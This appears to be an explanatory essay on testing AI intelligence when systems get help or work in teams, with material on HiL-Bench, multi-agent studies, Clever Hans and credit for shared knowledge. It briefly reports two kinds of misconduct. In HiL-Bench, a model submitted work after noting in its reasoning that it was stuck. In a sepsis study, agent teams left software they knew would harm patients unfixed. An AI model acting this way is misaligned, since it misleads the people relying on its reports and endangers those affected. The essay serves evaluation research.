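*E* is the set of all environments that a program could simulate, *μ* is one of them, and *V* is the total reward the agent can expect there. *K*(*μ*) is the length in bits of the environment's shortest program, like *H* in Chollet's formula. Each extra bit halves an environment's weight, so one with a 20-bit program counts 1,024 times as much as one with a 30-bit program. This measure counts only success, while Chollet's also divides by prior knowledge and experience.

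The weights come from Occam's razor, the principle that the simplest explanation of the evidence is the best. Asked to continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8, most people say 10. A complicated formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58 as the next, but that answer would be wrong on an IQ test. Legg and Hutter want their measure to reward agents, on average, for preferring the simpler rule.

The chess computer Deep Blue gets a very low score, because chess has a small weight and the machine can't do anything else. A crude program that keeps a table of which actions have worked would score higher, because it can learn a little in almost any environment.

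Other agents can be part of an environment, as long as a program could produce their behavior. But describing them takes extra bits. If a puzzle takes 100 bits to describe and adding an English-speaking tutor takes another 10,000, the version with the tutor has 1/2^10,000 of the weight of the version without one, so an agent could ignore every English-speaking tutor and lose almost none of its score.

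The formula gives an agent little weight because its program is long, not because it is clever. A program that plays perfect chess by checking every possible continuation is fairly short, though it would take far too long to run. Legg and Hutter suggest that a practical test could use a measure of complexity that also counts running time. The chess program would then get little weight too.

The definition treats help like any other feature of an environment. System C would do well wherever it could reach an expert. Legg and Hutter wouldn't mind how it got its answers, since they say they would accept even a gigantic lookup table if it worked well enough. But the simplest environments don't contain experts, so C's total would be very low.

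Like *H*, *K* is not computable, so nobody can calculate the score exactly. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (Legg and Veness, 2011) calls building a practical test from it "not straightforward". The obvious method is to test the agent in randomly generated environments, but *Definition and properties to assess multi-agent environments as social intelligence tests* (Insa-Cabrera and Hernández-Orallo, 2014) says it is virtually impossible to get an environment with any social behavior this way.

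*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports measuring success across many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. The objection has some force where other agents are concerned. Even if it is wise to prefer simple explanations, it doesn't follow that success in simple environments should matter most. People spend much of their lives dealing with other people, who are among the most complicated things they meet.

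### Selecting the other agents

José Hernández-Orallo and colleagues had a practical reason to want more social tests. When they tried a prototype test based on ideas like Legg and Hutter's, people scored about the same as some fairly simple learning programs. One possible explanation was that the test included hardly any other agents, so people's social abilities didn't help them.

In 2011 they proposed a way to choose the missing agents, which they named the Darwin-Wallace distribution after the two discoverers of natural selection. Insa-Cabrera, Benacloch-Ayuso and Hernández-Orallo (2012), in *On the influence of intelligence in (social) intelligence testing environments*, describe the procedure:

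1. Pick an environment at random, with simple ones more likely, as in Legg and Hutter's formula.
2. Fill it with agents picked in the same way. Nearly all of them will be very simple programs.
3. Let the agents interact for a number of steps and record their rewards.
4. Remove some agents, with a probability that depends on their rewards, and replace them with agents from the previous generation's mix. Sometimes replace the environment as well.
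5. Treat the result as the next generation and go back to step 3.

A system that takes the test in a late generation will be surrounded by agents that have done well among other agents.

Selection can overcome the preference for simple programs. Suppose one kind of agent takes 10 bits to describe and another takes 20. The simpler kind is 1,024 times as common at the start. If the complex kind does better, and its numbers relative to the simple kind double each generation, the two are equally common after 10 generations. After 20, the complex kind is 1,024 times as common.

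Insa-Cabrera and colleagues call the process "apparently intractable". It starts from *K*, which nobody can compute, and each generation would need huge numbers of agents to play in huge numbers of environments. An alternative that takes less computation is to fill the environments with existing AI programs. But the designers would need to know how intelligent those programs are, which is what the test is supposed to measure. They could start with programs that are easy to rank, use these to test better ones, and so on.

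### Scores that depend on the company

Legg and Hutter say one advantage of their measure is that an agent's score doesn't depend on how other agents perform. A test with rivals or teammates loses this advantage. Hernández-Orallo (2014), in *AI Evaluation*, points out that the result of a match is always relative to the other participants. The Elo system turns chess players' wins and losses into a rating, but winning half of one's games means something very different in a school club than in a world championship.

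Insa-Cabrera and Hernández-Orallo make this dependence explicit. They define social intelligence as an average over environments, roles and companions. In simplified notation,

$$
\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu} w(\mu) \sum_{i} w(i) \sum_{l} w(l) \, R(\pi, \mu, i, l)
$$

where *μ* is an environment, *i* is the role the agent plays in it (hunter or prey, for example), *l* is a line-up of other agents, and *R* is the agent's average reward. The designer chooses the weights *w*. Under this definition, a generous and outgoing agent that gets poor results isn't socially intelligent.

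The weights given to different line-ups can change the ranking. Suppose system X scores 80 among beginners and 40 among experts, while system Y scores 60 and 55. If 90% of the line-ups are beginners, X averages 76 and Y averages 59.5. If 90% are experts, X averages 44 and Y averages 55.5. Strong companions don't always make a test harder, because their effect also depends on whether they are on the agent's side.

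There may not even be a stable ranking. Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues note that as players of a two-player game get better, the strategies left in use can beat one another in a circle, as in rock-paper-scissors. Which strategy looks strongest then depends on how many players of each kind the tester puts in the pool.

A practical remedy is to test every system with one fixed set of companions. This makes scores comparable, but the set will become too easy as systems improve, and developers can train their systems to beat those companions. The Darwin-Wallace procedure would avoid both problems, but no one can run it.

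### When other agents are only noise

A test doesn't become social just because it includes other agents. Insa-Cabrera and colleagues give the extreme example of companions that are as reactive and intelligent as a stone. Their experiments also show that a drop in scores can be misleading.

The test used a small world of nine connected cells. One moving object, Good, left positive rewards behind it, and another, Evil, left negative ones. Three standard learning programs took the test alone. After 10,000 steps, they scored close to a program that just followed Good whenever it was in a neighboring cell. That program averaged a little above 0.5, and one that moved at random averaged 0.

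Then the researchers put these five programs and a sixth, which could foresee Good's next move, in the same world to compete for the rewards. Scores were bound to fall somewhat because the programs now had to share. But the three learners did no better than the random program, while the simple follower still collected a fair amount. Strong rivals weren't the main cause, since the learners still averaged less than 0.02 when the researchers removed the two best competitors and kept the random one.

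The learners had too many situations to handle. They kept a table with a separate entry for every arrangement of the cells' contents. Each extra agent could be in any of nine cells, so five companions multiplied the number of arrangements by 9^5, or 59,049. Even a companion that moves at random, with no pattern to learn, makes the table much longer.

The experiment does show a weakness in the three learners, since a flexible agent would soon learn to ignore a companion that didn't matter. Insa-Cabrera and colleagues guess that people would cope with such a companion, but ignoring irrelevant movement isn't a social skill.

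Insa-Cabrera and Hernández-Orallo therefore list properties that a social test should have. The agents' actions and rewards should depend on who else is present, and an agent should do better if it can anticipate what its rivals or teammates will do. The guards in some ARC-AGI-3 games partly meet this standard, because a player has to predict them. But if a guard walks the same route whatever the player does, the player can treat it as a moving obstacle.

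### What asking for help involves

An agent can meet all of these conditions without ever asking for anything. To ask well, it must notice that something is missing, judge whether asking is worthwhile, ask a question that gets a useful answer, and use the answer.

Judging whether to ask is a matter of comparing chances. Let *p* be the agent's chance of success if it guesses, *q* its chance if it asks, *V* the value of success and *c* the cost of the question, including the other person's time. Asking is worthwhile if

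$$
(q - p) \, V > c
$$

Suppose a test awards 100 points for success and deducts 5 for each question. An agent that expects a 20% chance of success by guessing and 90% after asking should ask, because the answer raises its expected score by 70 points before the deduction. An agent that is already 95% sure, and would only get to 98%, should not ask, because it would gain 3 points and lose 5. To apply this rule, the agent needs to know how likely it is to be wrong, so an overconfident agent will ask too few questions.

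HiL-Bench, the benchmark with the ask_human tool, tests most of these abilities. Trinh and colleagues built it from 150 software tasks and 150 database tasks, which contain 1,131 gaps. In 42% of the gaps, information is missing. One database question, for example, is about "quick pit stops" but doesn't define "quick". Another 36% are ambiguous, such as a request for "countries in the Middle East", a region that people define differently. The other 22% are contradictory, such as a question about schools in northern California that names schools in the south.

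The designers kept a task only if models passed it at most 5% of the time without asking and at least one model could pass it about 90% of the time when everything was supplied. An agent can therefore rarely pass by guessing, and most failures shouldn't be due to the difficulty of the work.

Most gaps become visible only after an agent starts work. Claude Opus 4.6 found 61% of the gaps in the database tasks when it had full access, but 11% when it could read the tasks without looking at the database. An agent can't do well by asking a list of questions at the start, as it could in many earlier benchmarks.

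The main score, Ask-F1, combines two percentages. Recall is the share of the gaps that the agent resolved by asking, and precision is the share of its questions that were relevant:

$$
\text{Ask-F1} = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}
$$

This kind of average is low if either percentage is low. If an agent resolves four of five gaps by asking 50 questions, only four of which are relevant, its recall is 80% but its precision is 8%, so its Ask-F1 is 14.5%.

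The table gives the results. A model passed a task if at least one of three attempts succeeded.

| Model | Passed with all information | Passed when it had to ask | Recall | Precision | Ask-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Database tasks** | | | | | |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 14.0% | 55.3% | 22.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 22.7% | 54.3% | 32.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 59.2% | 35.6% | 44.5% |
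| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 61.2% | 54.3% | 57.5% |
| **Software tasks** | | | | | |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 67.3% | 2.0% | 23.5% | 56.5% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 67.3% | 1.3% | 27.0% | 52.3% | 35.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.7% | 5.3% | 36.2% | 47.5% | 41.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 69.1% | 9.4% | 34.6% | 26.3% | 29.9% |

On the database tasks, all four models scored within five points of each other when they had all the information. When they had to ask for missing information, the best model passed more than seven times as many tasks as the worst. A test with complete instructions would not have shown this difference.

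The fall in the pass rate overstates how bad the models' questions were, because one unresolved gap is enough to fail a task. An agent that resolves each gap 61% of the time will resolve all four gaps in a four-gap task only about 14% of the time. With three independent attempts, it has about a 36% chance of doing so at least once, which is close to what Opus 4.6 achieved.

The models failed in different ways. OpenAI's models seldom noticed that anything was missing and worked confidently from wrong assumptions. Gemini asked many broad questions about the databases. An agent can also recognize that it needs help and still not get it. In 45% of one class of Claude's failures, the model wrote in its reasoning that it was stuck and then submitted its work anyway.

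A higher Ask-F1 doesn't always mean more success. On the software tasks, Claude had the lowest Ask-F1 but passed the most tasks. It asked many irrelevant questions, which lower Ask-F1 but don't prevent an agent from passing. Whether Claude was the best or the worst at asking depends on how heavily irrelevant questions are penalized, and Ask-F1 uses the same penalty for everyone.

System C would fail this test, since the tool supplies missing facts but never does the task. HiL-Bench therefore separates asking from delegation better than a test that provides a live expert. It is a weaker test of deciding whether to ask, because every task has at least three gaps, and an agent that always assumed something was missing would always be right. Adding some tasks without gaps, and counting the questions agents asked about them, would reveal this habit. The tool also never gives wrong answers, so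 agents don't need to judge whether to trust it.

These were leading models in the spring of 2026, and their developers have since released stronger ones. There is also evidence that models can learn to ask. Trinh and colleagues trained Qwen3 32B, a fairly small model, with a reward of 0.3 points for each relevant question and a penalty of 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated one. At the end, the model also received a reward for the share of gaps it had found. Without that final reward, asking a question would raise the expected score only if the question had more than a 25% chance of being relevant. After training, the model asked better questions and passed more tasks it hadn't seen before. Training on database tasks also improved its questions on software tasks, and vice versa, so it had apparently learned more than which facts database tasks tend to leave out.

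### Solo results and group results

A model that asks good questions may still do badly in a group. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) gave the same job either to one agent or to a team of nine, in which a project manager divided the work among eight programmers. All the agents ran on the same model.

In one job, the agents wrote software to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The software was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases while keeping the average cost per patient to $1,000 or less. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. No program could meet both goals. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so catching 95% of cases meant treating at least 27 patients. Treating those 27 and discharging the other 73 would cost an average of $1,445 per patient. The researchers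 wanted to see which goal the agents would sacrifice.

Teams generally missed more sepsis cases than single agents, but the difference varied between models. Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, caught a share of cases 59 percentage points lower as a team than as a single agent. The drop was 36 points for Opus 4.7 and only about 1 point for Sonnet 4.6. In a second job, recommending news articles while avoiding misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points. So neither a model's results as a single agent nor its results as a team on another job would have predicted how its team behaved.

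Much of the gap between single agents and teams in the sepsis job came from diffusion of responsibility, the tendency to leave a problem to somebody else. Team members less often tested the finished program on real data, and less often tried to fix it when they saw that it would harm patients. These behaviors statistically accounted for 84% of the gap. Reviewing each other's work didn't reliably help. The most reliable remedy was to put one programmer in charge of safety and have the manager write down the safety requirements.

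This is evidence about the teams' priorities more than their skill. A team that missed more cases also came closer to the other goal, spending less money. It did worse overall only if we assume that a single agent balances the two goals correctly, which is reasonable when a missed case is fatal. All five models were also versions of Claude.

*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) comes closer to measuring ability. It compares a single agent that serves every user (a coordinator) with a team in which each user has a separate agent. The users have different goals but share a resource, such as a computing budget or a clinic's calendar. The study covers 77 scenarios and up to five models.

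In the clinic scenarios, urgent patients called a clinic that was already full. To succeed, an agent had to book the patient before a deadline and find a new time for whoever lost an appointment. The table shows the success rates when the facts about each patient arrived over several calls.

| Model | One coordinator | One agent per patient | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 92.6% | 56.9% | −35.7 |
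| Claude Opus 5 | 84.6% | 70.2% | −14.4 |
| Qwen3.8 Max | 76.3% | 67.9% | −8.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 70.2% | 44.9% | −25.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 59.6% | 44.8% | −14.8 |

GPT-5.6 Sol was the best coordinator by eight points but came third when working in a team. The models' reasoning settings differed, so small differences between them mean little. When each patient gave all the facts in one call, Sol came first in both conditions, at 96.8% and 92.8%. A designer who tried only that version would have concluded that working in a team hardly affected Sol.

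Missing information explains only part of the decline. In 80% of the cases that Opus 5's teams missed, at least one agent had all the facts by the end, but the patient still didn't get an appointment. Across both versions of the clinic, Opus 5's teams also succeeded less often when the agents could message each other (69.5%) than when they couldn't (81.0%), perhaps because the shared patient notes already contained most of what they needed.

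In larger groups, where 4 to 16 researchers' agents shared a computing budget, Opus 5's teams achieved 30% of the best possible result, while its coordinator achieved 64%. As the teams grew from 4 agents to 16, the share of Sonnet 5's agents that did anything fell from 66% to 10%.

Some failures were due to the harness, the software around the model. When personal assistants arranged a shared order or booking, one user made a special request, such as ordering only a side dish. Somebody almost always sent the request to the agent that placed the order, but in a third to a half of the cases the agent hadn't received the message when it went ahead. Paliskara and colleagues reran the failed attempts with a rule that blocked checkout until the agent had read its messages. Opus 5's teams then honored the request 73% of the time, compared with 46% when the researchers reran the same attempts without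 the rule. As with memory in ARC-AGI-3, a low score may be due as much to the harness as to the model.

A little advice could also reverse the result. In the clinic, the researchers told each agent not to send urgent patients elsewhere, to act on information that came through another caller, and to make the booking before ending the call. This raised the success rate of Opus 5's teams from 70.5% to 95.3%, above the coordinator's 84.3%. The improvement shows that the agents were able to do the work together and mainly lacked a shared way of doing it. Because only the teams got the advice, the comparison doesn't show that teams are better than coordinators.

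Copies of one model also tend to make the same choice, which is a problem when a task requires them to choose differently. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), nine agents each decided whether to use service A, use service B or wait. The group could complete all eight available jobs only if at least six agents chose A and at least two chose B. If all nine reason alike and choose A, nobody uses B, even though A may have been a sensible choice for each agent. Giving each agent a different random number led to much better results than giving all nine the same number. In two of the models, results improved even though the agents chose each service about as often as they did when they had the same number.

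People in a badly organized team also leave problems to each other, so a fair test would put people in the same position. Srinivasan et al. and Paliskara et al. tested only machines, but *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (2026) compares them with people. Drivers, both people and agents, received the same traffic forecast and then chose a route. The agents tended to respond to the forecast in the same way, while people's habits varied more, which may have spread them more evenly over the roads. Agents did worse when more of the drivers were agents. With a smaller share of agents, people and agents both took about 61 minutes on average. With a larger share, people took 44 minutes and agents took 80.

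## Whose success is it when a system has help?

A group's result doesn't show what any one member contributed, so the main objection to allowing help in a test is that the helper may have earned the score. How serious this objection is depends on what the system does with the help. System C, from the earlier example, only forwards puzzles to an expert, whereas a pupil who takes a lesson on fractions then works out new sums alone. A manager who couldn't design a bridge may still know which engineers to hire and which of their claims to question.

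### Clever Hans

In Berlin in 1904, a horse named Clever Hans answered questions by tapping with a hoof. He seemed able to read, add, spell and name musical notes. In *Clever Hans*, the psychologist Oskar Pfungst describes testing him on every kind of question both when the questioner knew the answer and when nobody present did. When Hans had to tap the number on a card, he was right 98% of the time if the questioner had seen the card and 8% if not.

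In a test of addition, the trainer, Mr. von Osten, whispered one number in the horse's ear and Pfungst whispered another, so only the horse, Hans, could know the sum. Hans got 3 of 31 sums right, compared with 29 of 31 when the questioners knew the sum.

Pfungst then fitted Hans with large blinders. Hans was right in 6% of the tests in which he couldn't see the questioner and 89% of those in which he could. He was responding to the questioner's movements. After asking a question, people bent slightly forward, and Hans began to tap. When he reached the right number, they jerked their heads up a little without meaning to, and he stopped. The movements were so small that onlookers who didn't know about them missed them, however closely they watched.

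Careless tests had hidden this. Von Osten at first supplied blinders that were too small, and in 39 of 108 tests Pfungst couldn't tell whether Hans had peeked. Von Osten counted these as tests in which Hans saw nothing. That put Hans's success rate without seeing anyone at about 53%, high enough to suggest that he could really do arithmetic. An AI test can mislead in the same way if its hints sometimes leak the answer.

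### What would have happened otherwise

One way to assign credit is to ask what the helper would have achieved alone, but this standard would deny pupils credit for learning anything their teacher already knows. By this standard, system C adds nothing because the expert would score 100 without it, and Hans adds nothing because his questioners already knew the sums. The pupil adds nothing on the fractions test either, because the teacher would also get full marks.

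It is fairer to the pupil to ask how a weaker learner would have done with the same help. A pupil who does better than classmates after the same lesson must have contributed something. C still gets no credit, because any program that can forward a message would do as well with the same expert.

The same comparison works for a manager. Suppose a test is half chemistry and half history, and the manager can put each question to a chemist or a historian. Each expert is right on 90% of questions in their own field and 50% in the other. Choosing by coin toss would score 70%. A manager who always chose the right expert would score 90%, so their choices would add 20 points. If both experts were right 90% of the time in both fields, the same manager would add nothing, despite being just as good at choosing. The comparison therefore measures how much the manager's skill raised the score on this test,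 which may be little even if the manager is very skilled.

Clever Hans is a harder case for this criterion. A less observant horse with the same questioner would have failed nearly every question, so by this comparison Hans deserves almost the whole score. He showed remarkable skill at watching people, seeing movements that others standing nearby missed, but the test was supposed to measure arithmetic. Comparing him with a weaker horse would show that he contributed something, but not which skill he used.

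Pfungst found out where Hans's answers came from by changing what the helper knew. A tester could do the same with an AI system by giving it a tutor who knows the subject but hasn't seen the answers. Such a tutor would probably be less useful, so a somewhat lower score would prove little. A drop like Hans's, from 98% to 8%, would mean that the system had been getting its answers from the tutor.

### What remains when the help ends

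A second criterion is retention, or whether the system can still succeed without the helper. A retained score measures this. The pupil can still succeed, but System C can't, and neither could Hans, whom Pfungst described as "unable to work alone". Retention is a good test of who deserves credit for learning.

It is a bad test for the manager. Without the engineers, no bridge gets built, but nobody would conclude that the manager had done nothing. A manager's job is to get good results from other people's skills, and learning all those skills would take several lifetimes.

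Judging a system by what it retains can also give it too much credit. An engineer could permanently build the solution to a kind of puzzle into a system. The system would then solve every new puzzle of that kind without further help, just as a good pupil would. Chollet would credit the engineer, as he did for the 1960s program ANALOGY. A system that was taught and a system given the solution can get the same score, so a tester also has to know how much the system worked out for itself.

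### Choosing and checking help

The manager contributes judgment about whom to ask and what to believe. Philosophers disagree about how much of this judgment a person needs in order to deserve credit for what they learn from others. Much of their dispute about knowledge also applies to tests.

The philosopher John Greco argued that when we say people know something, we credit them with getting it right. A basketball player deserves credit for making a long shot through skill, but someone who can't play deserves none for a lucky one. On this view, a true belief is knowledge only if the believer got it right through ability.

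Lackey (2008) objects in *Knowledge and credit* with the case of Morris, who has just arrived at the station in Chicago and wants to find the Sears Tower. He asks the first adult he sees, who happens to be a lifelong resident. The resident correctly tells him that the tower is two blocks east, and Morris believes it at once. Lackey thinks that Morris now knows where the tower is but deserves no real credit for being right, because the resident's knowledge of the city explains his success.

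Greco replied that Morris has this knowledge only if he can tell good testimony from bad, and that this ability earns him the credit. Lackey asks how much ability Greco means. Morris would presumably not have believed someone who was obviously drunk, or who told him the tower was in France, but this basic ability doesn't explain why he was right about the tower's location. The ability to tell an honest resident from a plausible liar would explain more, but hardly anyone has it. If knowledge required it, we wouldn't even know the name of a stranger who introduced herself on a plane.

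Greco also argued that people can share credit, and that one person's share is "not swamped by the able performance of others". Another philosopher, Ernest Sosa, compares someone who accepts testimony to a quarterback, who deserves part of the credit for a touchdown pass. Lackey agrees that credit can be shared but doubts that Morris has earned any, comparing him to a quarterback who knows only not to throw to the other team or the crowd, and whose pass happens to reach a well-placed teammate.

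Lackey mainly argues that no standard of credit gives the right answer in every case. In one case, Fiona drives past a barn and correctly believes that it is one. She doesn't know that all the other barns in the area are fakes, so she is right largely by luck, and Greco's view is supposed to deny her credit. But her eyesight did far more to make her belief true than anything Morris did for his, so any standard low enough to give Morris credit would also give it to Fiona.

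In *The Transmission of Knowledge*, a book that grew out of Lackey's objection, Greco now treats some knowledge of this kind as the joint achievement of speaker and hearer. That seems a sensible description of a good lesson, in which both people work. It fits Morris less well, since he did so little.

Test designers have an easier problem than Greco, because they only need to decide how far they can attribute a result to the system, not whether the system knows something. Priest, discussing the dispute, separates attribution from whether someone deserves praise. Attribution can be a matter of degree. Lackey is willing to give some credit to a patient who researches doctors' credentials and consults the best one. An AI system that accepts the first hint is like Morris, while one that compares sources and tests their claims is more like this patient.

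If every helper is reliable, as in HiL-Bench, a test can't distinguish a system that judges the help it gets from one that accepts all of it, because both will end up with the right answer. To credit a system for good judgment, the test would have to include some helpers whose mistakes a careful system could detect.

But a learner can deserve credit without choosing or checking anything. Lackey points out that a student new to physics can't assess the teacher, and that many three-year-olds can't tell a reliable preschool teacher from an unreliable one. Children accept most of what they hear at school, but if they can then use it to solve new problems, it would be perverse to give the teacher all the credit.

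| Case | Does better than a weaker system with the same help? | Can still do the task without help? | Chooses and checks the help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| System C | No | No | No |
| Pupil | Yes, if others learn less from the lesson | Yes | Often not |
| Manager | Yes, if the experts differ | No | Yes |
| Clever Hans | Yes | No | Looks for cues but doesn't check them |

(Hans tried hard to keep the questioner in view, but anyone who knew the signals could make him tap any number.)

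System C fails on every count, so the objection that the score belongs to the helper is decisive against it, but not against the pupil or the manager. Their successes are evidence of different abilities. The pupil can do fractions. The manager can get a bridge built, which is useful, but it would take another test to find out whether the manager understands engineering. Hans's score was good evidence of sharp eyesight, but people mistook it for evidence that he could do arithmetic.

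### Is the test-taker one agent or a group?

All of this assumes that we can tell the system from its helpers. System C and its expert together would be a very good puzzle solver, just as Hans and a questioner who could add were together good at sums. To decide whether C deserves credit, we have to treat the expert as separate from C.

*Unsocial Intelligence* (Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart, 2024) separates two assumptions that researchers often make together. Ontological individualism is the view that intelligence belongs to individuals, such as one person or one AI system. Methodological individualism is the practice of testing individuals alone rather than among other agents. Most AI benchmarks rely on both.

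A designer can assume that intelligence belongs to a single agent without assuming that the test-taker must work alone. HiL-Bench, for example, scores a single agent but lets it ask questions. Having a team of AIs take ARC-AGI-3 with no outside contact would keep only the second assumption. To reject both, a designer could score whole teams on how well they deal with other teams.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom rejects the first assumption. As Blili-Hamelin and colleagues explain, he counts firms, academic communities and even humankind as ways of increasing intelligence, and thinks machines should also be compared with everyone's combined abilities. OpenAI's work on the Navier-Stokes equations, for example, used about 10,000 agents. Comparing them with one mathematician is a bit like comparing a university with one of its professors. A research community would be a fairer comparison, though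 much harder to measure.

Blair Attard-Frost rejects the second assumption. On this account, which Blili-Hamelin and colleagues support, measuring intelligence with standard tasks that individuals do alone is like studying a cell in a dish, and testers should look at how agents act in their normal surroundings. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues suggest that systems tested this way might cause fewer unexpected harms after release, since many past harms arguably came from tests that ignored the social setting. But they admit that systems that work in different settings may be hard to compare. That is a serious drawback for a test of general intelligence, which has to compare systems with people.

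They regard the choice between these approaches as partly a matter of values, because the tests researchers adopt influence what developers build. This is true, but some approaches still suit a given purpose better than others. If a hospital wants to know how an AI will work with its nurses, a score from testing the AI alone is a poor guide, whatever the hospital values.

### The model or the whole system

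Even a single AI product has many parts, such as instructions, tools and sometimes calls to other AI systems. Burnell and colleagues recommend testing the built-in parts together because developers often don't disclose how a product works inside, and its parts may be impossible to separate. Even if testers could isolate the model, testing it alone wouldn't show how the product performs in use.

They also argue that machines aren't unique in having parts, because the human brain has systems with different functions too. The comparison is reasonable for parts that are always present. A person has their whole brain available in every exam, but a model may lose access to a search engine or another company's AI.

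They worry that a better harness would make a model seem more intelligent, as a calculator might a person. This worry is less serious if we distinguish the claim that the system is more capable from the claim that the model is more intelligent, since the first can be true when the second is false. A person with a calculator can do more arithmetic, and an employer who provides calculators has good reason to test people with them. But the calculator doesn't improve the person's own arithmetic, so a test of that should take it away. Giving everyone a calculator would make the comparison fair, but the test still wouldn't measure mental arithmetic.

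### One system or an agent with helpers?

A system's boundary is harder to draw when its parts are AI agents. An agent might run 63 copies of itself, use a specialized model from the same company, or hire an outside service. The copies and the specialized model are built in if they come with the product, but the outside service is not.

Availability is probably the most useful criterion for deciding whether a team of agents is one system. If a buyer always gets all the agents together, the team is one system, because the buyer wants to know about the whole team. Any agents that may be missing when the buyer needs them are helpers. The boundary therefore depends on the purpose of the test. The same team is one system to a company that rents all of it, but an agent with helpers to a researcher who wants to know how well the leading agent reasons.

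Responsibility isn't clearly a better criterion, because blame and credit don't have to work the same way. *Commentary on ‘Socially Extended Scientific Knowledge’* (Sprevak, 2022) discusses an argument by the philosopher K. Brad Wray that investigators of malpractice in scientific teams generally blame one person, which suggests that credit for a discovery also belongs to an individual. But one person can ruin a result with invented data even when a sound result needs the honest work of forty people. Similarly, a single careless agent could cause an AI team to fail at a task that no single agent could have completed.

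Testers can sometimes measure what each part of a team contributes by replacing that part. In a team with a coordinator and several workers, for example, the tester can use a strong or a weak model in either role.

| Coordinator | Workers | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | Weak | 30 |
| Strong | Weak | 40 |
| Weak | Strong | 85 |
| Strong | Strong | 90 |

A strong coordinator adds 10 points when the workers are weak and 5 when they are strong, or 7.5 on average. Strong workers add 55 or 50, or 52.5 on average. The two averages add up to the 60-point difference between the worst team and the best. Economists call this way of dividing a result the Shapley value. A company that presented the score of 90 as its coordinator's achievement would be crediting the coordinator with the workers' contribution. The figures depend on how weak the weak models are, so a tester has to say which ones they used.

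If all the agents are copies of one model, dividing the credit among them hardly matters, because all of it goes to that model. But the tester should report how many copies there were, since 64 copies that together score 90 may be less impressive than one copy that scores 85.

### Solo ability and ability with AI

With enough data, researchers can also separate people's contributions from their helper's. Riedl and Weidmann (2026), in *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, analyzed the answers of 667 people to multiple-choice questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning. Each person answered three questions alone and then nine with an AI model they could talk to. Each was randomly assigned either OpenAI's GPT-4o or the much weaker Llama 3.1 8B.

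Their statistical model gives each person two abilities, *θ* for working alone and *κ* for working with AI:

$$
P(\text{correct}) =
\begin{cases}
f(\theta - \beta) & \text{alone} \\
f(\kappa - \beta - \gamma) & \text{with AI}
\end{cases}
\qquad f(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-x}}
$$

Here *β* is the difficulty of the question for someone working alone, and *γ* is how much the difficulty changes with AI. If a person's ability equals the difficulty, the chance of a correct answer is 50%, and if their ability is one unit higher, the chance is 73%. Because the model accounts for difficulty, answering a run of easy questions isn't enough to make a person seem able.

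People working alone got 55.5% of the questions right, while GPT-4o alone got 71% and Llama 39%. Working with GPT-4o raised people's accuracy by an estimated 24 points, and working with Llama by 16. (In a 2025 version of the study, Riedl and Weidmann estimated gains of 29 and 23 points.) People gained from Llama even though it was worse than they were, so they can't simply have been copying its answers. They also improved on questions the AI couldn't solve by itself.

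The pairs with GPT-4o did better than either partner alone, which is unusual. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy*, a 2025 re-analysis of 74 studies, found that on average pairs did not beat the better partner working alone, and that most of the studies gave people little chance to learn.

People's ability to answer questions alone was related to their ability with AI, but distinct from it. A statistical model with two abilities predicted unseen answers better than a model with one, and the correlation between the two abilities was 0.34. But three solo questions are very few, and among people who answered six, the correlation was 0.64, which is probably closer to the truth. Even then, Riedl and Weidmann calculate that at least 38% of the variation in ability with AI is unrelated to solo ability. The best solo performers were therefore likely to stay near the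 top when they worked with AI, but some people overtook them.

What made people good at working with AI is less certain. Riedl and Weidmann had language models rate each person's messages for theory of mind, here meaning signs that the person was considering what the AI knew and could do. People with higher ratings did better with AI, but not clearly better alone. On the main measure, the difference between the ratings' effects with AI and alone was barely distinguishable from zero, though a narrower measure gave a stronger result. The ratings also come from the messages the AI was answering, so they may partly reflect clear writing.

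Riedl and Weidmann applied their method to a second experiment, in which 1,621 people saw an AI's advice and its explanation but couldn't reply. People did worse with the AI than without it on every question the AI got wrong. Their gains came almost entirely from accepting its advice when it was right, so much of the credit belongs to the AI. The tasks and AI models also differed from those in the first experiment, so the lack of conversation may not be the only reason for the different results. But the comparison suggests that a score earned in conversation can show more of what the learner contributes than one earned with fixed hints, which may mostly reflect the quality of the hints.

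These results are about people with AI helpers, and nobody has shown that AI systems with human helpers follow the same pattern. The results do show a similar problem with solo scores. GPT-4o scored 32 points higher than Llama when each worked alone, but only about six points higher when each worked with a person. Each person worked with only one of the models, so the study can't show whether some people and models suit each other especially well. To find that out for AI systems, researchers would have to pair each of many systems with each of many helpers.
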